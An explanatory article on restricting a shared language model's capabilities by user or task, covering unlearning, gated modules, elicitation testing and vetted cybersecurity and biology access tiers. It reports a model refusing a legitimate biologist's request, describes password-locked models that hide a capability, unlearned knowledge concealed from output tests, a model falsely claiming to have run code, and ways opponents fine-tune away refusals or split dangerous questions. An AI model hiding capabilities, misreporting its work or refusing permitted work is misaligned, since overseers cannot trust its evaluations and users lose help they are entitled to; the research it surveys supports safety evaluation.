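# Restricting what a shared AI model can do, by task or by user

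## What it means to restrict a capability in a shared model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company that offers one normally runs the same model for all of its customers. Restricting a capability means making one of the model's abilities unavailable to some customers, or for some uses, while keeping it available for the rest. Developers want to do this mainly in fields such as virology and computer security, where the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. Some methods leave the model unchanged and filter its answers account by account, while others change how the developer trains it.

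*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need the answer, but someone with a harmful aim could also ask, as one of a series of ordinary questions whose answers add up to something dangerous. A rule based only on the wording must either refuse a virologist who asks this or answer an anonymous user who does. The virologist could mention working at a research institute, but anyone can type that. Wybitul therefore wants evidence about the user from outside the conversation, such as a confirmed affiliation.

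Providers turn away some legitimate users. In September 2026 the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research a method for breaking open human cells in clinical samples. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and every other model in the comparison answered. Providers also risk helping with dangerous work. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic the same month, in which scientists had used Claude for work that might have helped someone develop biological weapons. A provider therefore cannot decide whether to help a user based on profession alone.

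### Parameters, training and ablation

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine its output. Large models have many billions of them, mostly arranged in matrices, and running the model mostly means multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by these matrices. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and runs the model on an enormous amount of text, in batches. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have predicted that batch better. Fine-tuning applies the same process to an already trained model, using a small dataset.

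Fine-tuning can leave the original parameters unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that the provider can load or leave out. The most common kind, LoRA, is low-rank, meaning that it adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which contains about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter contains 131,072, or less than 1% as many.

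Ablation means switching off part of a model while it runs, for instance by setting the output of one module to zero. The module's parameters stay in storage, and the provider can switch the module back on for the next request.

### Capabilities, profiles and principals

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. A capability profile is the set of capabilities that one user or deployment may have. For example, an anonymous account might have only general abilities, while a vaccine laboratory might also have virology and a security firm might also have cybersecurity. To test whether a restriction works, researchers measure the model on a forget set, which covers the capabilities they want to restrict, and a retain set, which covers those they want to keep. Any performance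 lost on the retain set because of the restriction is called collateral.

The party that holds a profile is a principal. The term comes from computer security, where Saltzer and Schroeder used it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for the entity that receives authorisations. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) count users, endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) and API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) as principals. One person with a laboratory account and a private account can be two principals. Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that grants access to something, not an ability.

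Security engineers have a standard rule called the principle of least privilege, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes as limiting users' access to the minimum they need for their assigned tasks. Conventional software can follow this rule because its resources are separate objects, so an operating system can withhold one file and open another. A language model has no separate virology file to withhold. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, identify this as the main obstacle, because nobody had settled what "access" would mean inside a model. They propose defining a user's privilege as whatever internal computation the user's request can reach.

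### Why abilities share parameters

Ordinary pretraining updates the same matrices on every batch of text, whatever its subject, and much of what helps a model predict a virology paper also helps it predict a medical textbook. This causes entanglement, where two capabilities depend on the same parameters, so changing one changes the other.

The limited number of dimensions in a model adds to this. Researchers often describe a model's internal vectors as sums of features, such as "this text is in French", each with its own direction. A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) hypothesizes that networks represent more than *m* features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because overlapping features then rarely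 interfere. The hypothesis also explains why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical lower bound on the overlap that crowding forces. Among *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of at least √((*d* − *m*)/(*m*(*d* − 1))). This bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane but only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, so crowding by itself need not produce large overlaps in a wide network. When two capabilities overlap heavily, the more likely reason is that they use some of the same knowledge.

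A small example shows what overlap does to a restriction. Suppose that task A depends on how far a layer's output vector extends along a direction *u*, and task B on how far it extends along a direction *v*. Both directions have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Then *v* splits into a part along *u* and a part at right angles to it:

*v* = 0.6*u* + 0.8*w*,

where *w* has length 1 and is perpendicular to *u*. To restrict task A, the developer deletes *u*, so that everything along that direction becomes zero. Task A loses its whole signal. Of task B's signal, 0.8*w* survives, which is 0.8 of its length and 64% of its squared length. That 36% loss is collateral, and it grows quickly with the overlap. At a cosine of *c*, task B keeps 1 − *c*² of its squared length: 99% when *c* is 0.1, but 19% when *c* is 0.9.

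The developer could protect task B by deleting only the part of *u* perpendicular to *v*. Task B then stays whole, but task A keeps 0.6 of its length, or 36% of its squared length, so the restriction is incomplete. With these two directions, no deletion of a single direction removes A entirely and spares B entirely. If the developer deletes all of *u* instead, further training may repair some of B's loss by shifting its readout towards *w* and scaling the result up, though this scales up any noise as well. A model that favoured the right answer by a wide margin may also still choose it despite the weaker signal.

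Real networks show the same pattern. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same text from English Wikipedia. They steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small reserved group of parameters, for a share of the training steps that ranged from none in one model to all in another. More steering left biology better separated from other subjects in the models' internal vectors. The team then applied three methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a model. They compared the models after loss, the error in predicting text, had risen by the same amount on biology. Under two of the methods, the best-separated models had about a quarter of the collateral damage of the most entangled one. Under the third, they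 had about three quarters, with overlapping margins of error. The team acknowledges that the steering may have changed more than the overlap between subjects, but the text and unlearning methods were identical for all six models.

Unlearning does more collateral damage to subjects close to the one being removed. In those experiments, performance fell most in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern for individual test items. The closer a retained item is to the forget set in the model's internal space, the more the model's answer to it degrades after unlearning. Removing virology is therefore likely to degrade the model's answers more for an immunologist than for a historian.

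### Where a restriction can sit

A provider can restrict a capability with software outside the model that checks the account, the request and the answer. The provider can easily give each account different settings, and some providers already sort accounts into verified tiers. The model itself works the same way for everyone, so it still has the capability that the software blocks.

A developer can also restrict a capability by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, or to answer them only when the prompt contains a password or states a role. Such a model can treat principals differently only if something in the prompt distinguishes them. The model keeps the ability, and as Rauba and colleagues point out, some prompts or repeated sampling can still bring it out.

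A more recent option is to vary which parameters run. Once the provider's software has identified the principal, it loads an adapter or ablates a module for that request. Rauba and colleagues vary the restriction by degrees. They rewrite each selected matrix as a product of two thinner ones, whose components have a fixed order, and use only the first *g* components. A low *g* makes less computation available, and the maximum restores full operation. All principals still share one stored model. It is hard to ensure that the capability depends on the parameters that the provider switches off.

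The last place to restrict a capability is in the model's parameters. Developers can leave the relevant material out of the pretraining data (data filtering) or try to remove the capability after training (unlearning). Either way, the restriction applies to everyone who uses the resulting weights, including a vetted virologist. Giving some users a capability that others lack then requires a second model.

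*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, classifies these methods slightly differently. It separates detection from access control, both of which operate outside the model. It treats refusal training as "behavioral alignment", and filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation". Choosing parameters for each request fits none of these categories well. According to the report, developers in mid-2025 relied more on measures applied after deployment than on exploratory ways of limiting capabilities, such as unlearning, because the post-deployment measures could be implemented and assessed more reliably. Developers usually combine several layers of mitigations.

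### What an opponent may hold

How well a restriction works depends on what the person trying to get around it can do. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for attempts to bring out a capability that a model does not show by default. Developers also use elicitation to test their own restrictions.

Someone with query access can only send requests and read the outputs, but they can try many times, with different wordings and from several accounts. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to this case and assume that the provider has tied each request to the right principal. Even then, principals can cooperate. If one account can use virology and another cybersecurity, two people who share their results have both, so a provider has to consider what groups of accounts can do together. People can also use the outputs to train another model.

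A hosted fine-tuning service gives an opponent more influence over the model, because customers can change the parameters without holding them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and serves the result. This threatens trained refusals in particular, because further training can remove them. The provider can still inspect the examples and keep its filters in place. It can also leave a restricted module switched off, although the new training may rebuild the ability in the parameters that still run.

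An opponent with weight access has the parameters on a private machine, because the developer released them or someone stole them. Account checks and outside filters no longer apply, and the opponent can fine-tune the model without supervision and switch on any module in the file. Vanagas and colleagues state that their own method, which varies how much of each matrix runs, does not withstand changes to the weights. For ablation to be effective in an open release, the developer has to delete the module from the file first, as Roland and colleagues suggest.

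Opponents with the same access can differ greatly in resources. Roland and colleagues tested their 800-million-parameter models by fine-tuning them on 512 text sequences from each restricted field, about half a million tokens (word fragments). They describe this as a limited opponent and expect that substantially more data or computing power would partly restore a capability, even in a model trained with the relevant material filtered out. A claim that a restriction holds therefore means little unless it specifies the opponent's access, data and computing power.

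### A separate model for every profile

If cost were no object, the developer would train a separate model for each profile, leaving the data that profile excludes out of pretraining. The anonymous user's requests would go to a model trained without the virology papers, and the virologist's requests to a model trained with them. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard, and models trained this way resist later fine-tuning better than models that have gone through unlearning.

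With filtering, *N* profiles need *N* training runs, because the developer has to filter the data before the model learns from it. Each pretraining update starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier text, and the finished parameters don't show which papers contributed what. The developer therefore cannot subtract the virology papers from a finished model to get the model that would have existed without them.

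Roland and colleagues used general text and text from four special fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. They considered five profiles, one with general abilities only and four that each added a single field. Filtering required training a separate model for each profile, which took five times the computation of a single model and left five full sets of parameters to store and serve. If customers could have any combination of the four fields, there would be 16 profiles, and with ten fields there would be 1,024. Many of the resulting models would have few users, but the provider would have to keep each one available.

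Useful and dangerous abilities may rest on the same knowledge, and even unlimited money would not remove this entanglement. Roland and colleagues accept that it may then be impossible to separate the abilities cleanly by any method. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can combine harmless pieces of training data into an ability the developer meant to exclude, and that removing everything relevant would badly damage the model's usefulness in science and medicine. For example, a model trained without any virology papers would probably still learn a good deal from immunology about which parts of a viral protein antibodies recognise.

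## How to tell a removed capability from a hidden one

A model that does no better than guessing on virology questions may know no virology, or it may know the answers and not give them. In the second case, another prompt or a little fine-tuning can elicit the answers. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models that hide a capability. They trained each one to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They say a model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it cannot include a French–English dictionary. A tester without the password sees only the weak performance, and failing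 to find a better prompt does not prove that none exists.

Removal takes a capability out of the computation the provider runs for a request, while suppression only stops it from showing. Ablating a module that held all of a model's virology knowledge would count as removal for that request. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead treats a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the weights stay the same, even if light fine-tuning would restore some of it. That standard is adequate against an opponent who can only query the model, but not against one who can train it.

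### Accuracy on the forget and retain sets

The simplest measurement is accuracy before and after the restriction. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a good restriction brings accuracy on the forget set close to 25% and leaves accuracy on the retain set unchanged. A forget score well below 25% is a warning that the capability may be hidden rather than removed, because, as Vanagas and colleagues point out, a model can consistently avoid the right answer only by identifying it.

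The result also depends on which questions the tester asks and how they are worded. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that combined several facts usually recovered unlearned facts more often than direct questions did. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models some invented facts, applied unlearning, and compared the results with models that had gone through the same training without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the comparison models on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was still 2.82 nats lower, on average, than on facts they had never learned. A difference of 2.82 nats, a unit of log probability, multiplies a probability by about 17.

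### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure loss on text from the restricted field instead of accuracy on questions. Loss is hard to interpret by itself, because a model may improve by 0.1 in a few steps early in training and need thousands of steps for the same gain later. They therefore convert loss into training time. They train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each field about 100 times along the way, and fit a curve *L*(*s*) that gives the loss at step *s*. The inverse curve, *L*⁻¹, gives the step at which the baseline had a particular loss. The compute ratio is then

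CR = *L*⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / *L*⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology text at step *s* is *L*(*s*) = 2 + 10*s*^(−0.25) and training lasts 10,000 steps. The baseline's final loss is 2 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.0. A restricted model has a loss of 3.19. The baseline reaches that loss when 10*s*^(−0.25) = 1.19, which gives *s* = (10/1.19)⁴, or about 4,987. The compute ratio is 4,987/10,000, or about 0.50.

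This curve is invented. Roland and colleagues fit a curve with no constant like the 2 here, so every positive loss corresponds to some step, and a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

A ratio of 0.50 does not mean half the capability. In the example, the baseline's loss falls from 12 at step 1 to 3.19 at step 4,987 and 3.0 at the end, so 98% of its improvement comes in the first half of training. A loss of only 3.78 would lower the ratio to 0.10. The tester has to measure separately how many virology questions the model can answer at any of these points.

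Forget ratios also stay well above zero when the model has never seen the restricted material. Most of the words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a model learns to predict from any text. Roland and colleagues found that, in a sentence about a herpes virus, removing virology raised the loss on terms such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly at all on function words. They also trained models of 26 million parameters on children's stories, leaving out certain topics, and these models still had an average ratio of 0.78 on stories about the missing topics. The sensible target for any other method in the same experiment is therefore 0.78 rather than zero. Roland and colleagues suspect that generic language accounts for less of the improvement as models grow, so the target may be lower for larger models.

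### Probes and the masking gap

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors. If the probe predicts correct answers that the model does not give, the information is still in those vectors.

Vanagas and colleagues use probes to define two conditions. A restriction achieves behavioural separation, within a tolerance ε, if the model's accuracy on the restricted field is at most chance plus ε. It achieves representational separation, within a tolerance δ, if even the best probe from a class chosen in advance scores at most chance plus δ. The masking gap is the smallest δ that works minus the smallest ε that works. They call a restriction a filter if it withholds answers and leaves the capability intact, whether it does so outside the model or in the model's last layer. A gate removes the capability. An invented example with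 four-option questions shows the difference:

| | Model's accuracy | Best probe's accuracy | Smallest ε | Smallest δ | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 65% | 65% | 40 points | 40 points | 0 |
| Filter | 25% | 65% | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Gate | 26% | 27% | 1 point | 2 points | 1 point |

The unrestricted model has no masking gap either, so a small gap is good news only when both accuracies are low.

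The model's output layer computes its answer from the same vectors that the probe uses. If every probe in a class that includes this layer fails, the model must fail too. But a probe may succeed even when the model fails, because the answer may still be present in a direction that the output layer does not use.

A probe can suggest a capability the model lacks or miss one it has. Researchers train probes on correct answers, so a probe may learn the task from its own training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trace this worry to a 2019 paper by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Vanagas and colleagues check for it with a control probe, which is the same classifier trained on shuffled answers. The real probe has to beat the control's score, which shows what fitting alone can achieve. They also built a deliberate filter by scrambling the scores of the four answer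 letters after the unrestricted model had finished computing, which showed how large the gap between the probe's score and the model's could get. Their chemistry probe was too weak, scoring 34.3% on the unrestricted model when the model itself scored 47.8%. If such a probe finds no chemistry knowledge, that is poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

Even a good probe examines only what the model computes on a given input. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that probes score poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts internal vectors on harmful prompts, even though cleverly written prompts can still extract the knowledge. Recent probing results conflict. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* reports that its readout of unlearned models, including RMU ones, drops to the level for facts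 the model never knew. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses a decoder that generates free text from each layer, and concludes that unlearning mostly leaves the content in place and makes the output insensitive to it. A stronger decoder can find more, but it can also learn more from its own training, so it needs stricter controls.

### Testing on data that did not guide the choice

Developers usually try many versions of a restriction and keep the one that scores best, so its score tends to overstate its effect. Suppose 200 candidates all lower accuracy on the restricted field to exactly 45%, and the developer tests each on 200 questions. Sampling error has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 200 scores will be around 35%, and the developer will choose that candidate and overstate its effect by about 10 points.

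Vanagas and colleagues guarded against this by splitting every benchmark in half before they measured anything. They searched for restrictions on one half and tested them on the other half once, at the end. Their chosen chemistry restriction lowered chemistry accuracy by 16.0 points on the search half but only 5.3 on the held-out half. For cybersecurity, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on the search half but rose by 1.0 on the held-out half. The masking gap for chemistry also shrank, from 53% of the gap in their deliberate filter to 7%. On the search half, they found a strong correlation (0.88) suggesting that a tester could detect masking from outputs alone by combining restrictions. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39, with too few cases to distinguish it from zero, and they withdrew the finding.

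### Eliciting a capability or teaching it again

Researchers also test a restriction by trying to undo it. Roland and colleagues measure the compute ratio on the restricted field after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, and call this elicited forget performance. For their 800-million-parameter models, they used half a million tokens, about 1.3% of each field's training text. They trained for up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate text.

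Alternatively, a tester can set a target performance and count the steps or examples needed to reach it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that unlearned models needed fewer steps when the lost facts had remained more accessible inside them (a rank correlation of −0.70), although this did not predict which facts would return.

If fine-tuning brings a capability back, it may have either elicited a hidden capability or taught it again. Greenblatt and colleagues knew the capability was hidden because they had hidden it themselves. In other models, the score before fine-tuning isn't enough to tell which happened. Mao and colleagues took two saved copies of one model from different points in its training, both with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. They then trained both copies in the same way, with rewards for correct answers. The best runs reached 8.5% accuracy from one copy and 55%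 from the other.

Speed is a clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from fine-tuning. They add up the loss on each example just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × (final loss on new examples).

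On a set of 100 four-option questions, guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per question. A model with a hidden capability might have a loss of 2 bits on each of the first three questions and 0.1 on each one after that. With a final loss of 0.1, its EDL is 3 × (2 − 0.1) = 5.7 bits. A model that has to learn the subject might improve evenly from 2 bits to 0.1 over the 100 questions, for an EDL of about 95 bits, even though both models start and finish with the same loss. A low EDL does not prove that the capability was already there, because one example can sometimes resolve much of a model's uncertainty about a simple rule.

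Deeb and Roger object that step counts have no natural baseline. Nobody knows in advance how many steps would mean that a fact was hidden, and a method that only slows down fine-tuning looks like removal. They therefore collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on 628 questions and test it on 157 others. If it answers those correctly, the facts must still have been in its weights. The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on the 157 questions divided by that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method they tried, at settings that kept retain accuracy within 5% of the original. The rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80%, a model with none of the facts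 left would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 31%.

The method assumes that learning some facts does not teach the others. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on the held-back birthdays after fine-tuning on the rest. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar result. Fine-tuning a model on some identifiers for biology terms made it correct on only 5.8% of 379 others, mostly ones it could already produce occasionally. The assumption fails for skills such as coding, because practice on one problem helps with the next.

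Mao and colleagues suggest rewarding answers at random, a test that might suit skills better. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so they cannot teach the model those answers. But results vary a lot between runs. In one set of 16, the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points, so a few failed runs would be weak evidence that a skill had been removed.

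### Comparing with a model that never had the capability

The most direct solution is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never had the capability. Any gain in that model comes from what the fine-tuning taught it. In the children's story experiment, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each missing topic. The ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for models trained without those topics, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for models treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a model towards uncertainty on the data it is meant to forget. The margins of error for the two groups overlapped before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Without the comparison, a tester might have mistaken the whole rise under MaxEnt for recovered knowledge, or taken 0.87 as a sign that data filtering had failed.

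The tester can also fine-tune both models on harmless text that leaves out the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that this tends to bring the material back in an unlearned model. Ideally, it would not do so in a model retrained without the material. For this reason, *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends judging recovery against a retrained model.

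Fine-tuning can help distinguish a hidden behaviour from an absent one, but only if it trains a suitable number of parameters. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only in response to hard-to-find prompts. When they trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on examples of this behaviour, the model reached 64% of the score it got from training the whole adapter. For two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model, the figure was 0%. This difference disappeared when they trained the whole adapter, because the model learned all three behaviours, and when they trained too few parameters, because it learned none.

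A model that never had the capability is also a noisy standard for comparison. When Yang and Yeung retrained their comparison models, the loss on individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten. They also tried fixed pass marks for forgetting, retained performance and behaviour after relearning, but the comparison model, which had never seen the facts, met all of them in only 1 of 45 trials. Pass marks must therefore be based on such models' scores, preferably over several training runs.

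Training even one comparison model may cost too much. Yang and Yeung's cheaper check compares the loss on supposedly forgotten facts with the loss on similar facts that the model was never trained on, using new wordings for both. It correctly rejected models that still contained the facts in all 45 trials and accepted the comparison model in 44. The check requires similar facts that were definitely not in the training data, which is easier to ensure for invented facts than for virology. Tests that look only at outputs can also miss deliberate hiding. When Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the forbidden answers in a model that still contained them, the model passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 trials.

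## Verified accounts and adjustable filters around one model

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted customers help with cybersecurity that they withhold from the public, and OpenAI does the same for biology. They check who holds an account, then relax the filters around the model for that account. Some tiers also offer a different model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy that the leading developers are converging on.

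### How a request passes through the checks

Suppose a bank has a red team, which attacks the bank's own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic's customer help page *Cyber Verification Program* explains how the bank can get Claude's help with this. An administrator applies for the whole bank, with a photo ID and the bank's registration number. The administrator must also name the team, prove that the bank runs a security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests in advance. Anthropic aims to decide such cases within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

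For most companies, approval takes effect only after the administrator assigns the access to a role or a workspace (a separate area of the company's account). The principal is then that role or workspace rather than the whole bank, so a colleague in the mortgage department still has the ordinary filters.

When a team member sends a request, it is checked by classifiers, which are programs that label text by subject or risk. They work separately from the refusals that Anthropic has trained into the model. The blogger van de Meer (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a document can trigger a block even if the question is harmless. They can also stop an answer partway. Before van de Meer was approved, a classifier labelled the session "cyber" and cut off Claude Opus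 5.5, and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. The classifiers block less for approved users.

Anthropic normally requires members of the programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, the programme had a single level and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic announced three tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, a post of October 6, 2026. All of them include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2. Because every tier has the same models, moving up a tier changes only what the filters allow.

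Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking whether a reported weakness is real. Individuals can apply for it, including independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a weakness). Only organisations can have it, for up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It is limited to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

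Customers outside these tiers can still ask Claude to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts, but the filters block most other security work. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. The programme adjusts only the cybersecurity filters, so a penetration tester has the same biology filters as everyone else.

### OpenAI's two cybersecurity tiers

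OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the cybersecurity filters OpenAI normally places around it. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further, both to improve it at specialised tasks and to make it refuse less. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports that the programme has approved 2,000 organisations.

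OpenAI measured how often each version responded to a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The public version of Sol completed 1.5% of them. Removing the filters raised this to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the difference on these requests came from further training, because removing the filters left Sol's own refusals in place. The filters probably matter more for ordinary defensive work, which Sol does not refuse but which OpenAI acknowledges the filters can block.

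### Vetted access to biology models

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gave GPT-5.5 further training to create this version, so that it would not refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customer organisations, which must show a legitimate research purpose, proper oversight and adequate security. No automatic monitor blocks dangerous answers as the model produces them. OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards and can revoke access, but it cannot take back answers a customer has already received.

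The GPT-Rosalind family left preview on September 11 and became available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the family's two current tiers. Discovery, for everyday scientific work, uses Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research, for frontier biology, includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Organisations with Discovery access need a further review before moving to Research.

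The two companies' programmes therefore combine changes to the filter with changes to the model:

| Access | Model that answers | Difference from ordinary public access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tiers, using Opus or Sonnet 5.5 | The public model | Cybersecurity filters block less |
| Anthropic's tiers, using Mythos | A model reserved for vetted users | Different model, with filters set by tier |
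| Daybreak Blue, using GPT-5.6 Sol | The public model | No cybersecurity filters around the model |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Further training, including fewer refusals |
| GPT-Rosalind | A specialised biology model | Further training, with safeguards set by tier |

Mythos is hard to classify. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, and Axios calls it a version of the Mythos class with added protections. That description doesn't establish whether Fable 5 and Mythos have the same weights.

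### Government approval in June 2026

For a short time, the US government also decided who could use new models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this a temporary step and said it should not become the normal process.

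These limits did not last. By August 11, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) described general users of Sol, and in October Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 among its generally available models. The government still helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier.

### Wybitul's argument for access control

These programmes resemble a proposal that Wybitul made in 2025 for resolving the dual-use dilemma, the problem that wording alone cannot separate legitimate users from dangerous ones. The argument has five premises:

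1. For many requests, the harm depends on who is asking and why.
2. What users write about themselves is weak evidence.
3. Verified credentials are better evidence because they are harder to fake.
4. Classifiers can reliably sort a model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology.
5. A provider can set a credential for each category that is strict enough for the risk.

If all of this is true, checking credentials resolves the dilemma. Wybitul suggests beginning with two levels. Most content would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. If an unverified user's request clearly fell into one of these areas, the system would refuse it and explain which credential was missing. If the request was borderline, the system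 would answer and keep extra logs. It would refuse plainly harmful requests from everyone.

Wybitul expects this to stop people from splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, because an unverified user could not get answers to the parts either. That works only if the provider's categories are broad enough to cover the parts. The question about which features of a virus antibodies recognise would have to count as advanced virology, and then a student revising for an immunology exam could not ask it without a credential. A narrower category would let the student ask, but it would also let unverified users get answers to some of the parts.

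Verifying users can prevent many false blocks while letting through few additional harmful requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of these and 1% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful requests but also flags 9,999 legitimate ones. If verified professionals sent 6,000 of the wrongly flagged requests and 2 of the harmful ones, lifting the filter for them avoids 6,000 false blocks and still catches about 93 harmful requests. The trade-off looks much worse if dangerous users can easily get verified, or if most of the people wrongly blocked cannot.

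### Detecting risk with gated modules

Wybitul's most technical premise is the one about reliable classifiers. A classifier outside the model has to be fast and cheap to run, so it may be less capable than the model it checks, and a user may get the model to write something the classifier fails to recognise. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an announcement about wider access to Mythos, called it a major challenge to make cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough.

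Wybitul proposes building the detector into the model instead. The developer adds a small expert module for each risk category, with a gate that switches it on. During training, only examples from that category, such as virology papers, update the module's parameters, a technique called gradient routing. A separate training signal trains the gate to open on the same examples. When a user asks about viral proteins, the gate opens, and software outside the model detects this and checks the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required credentials, the software blocks the answer.

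This design could detect virology questions even when the user disguises them, because the model needs to open the gate to the module to answer them well. But this works only if most of the virology knowledge is in the module. If entanglement leaves enough of it in the rest of the model, the model could answer with the gate closed, and the software would not detect the question. Wybitul proposes the design as a theoretical direction and has not tested it. Removable modules are trained similarly, but the provider switches the module off instead of monitoring whether the gate opens.

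### Mistaken approvals and false blocks

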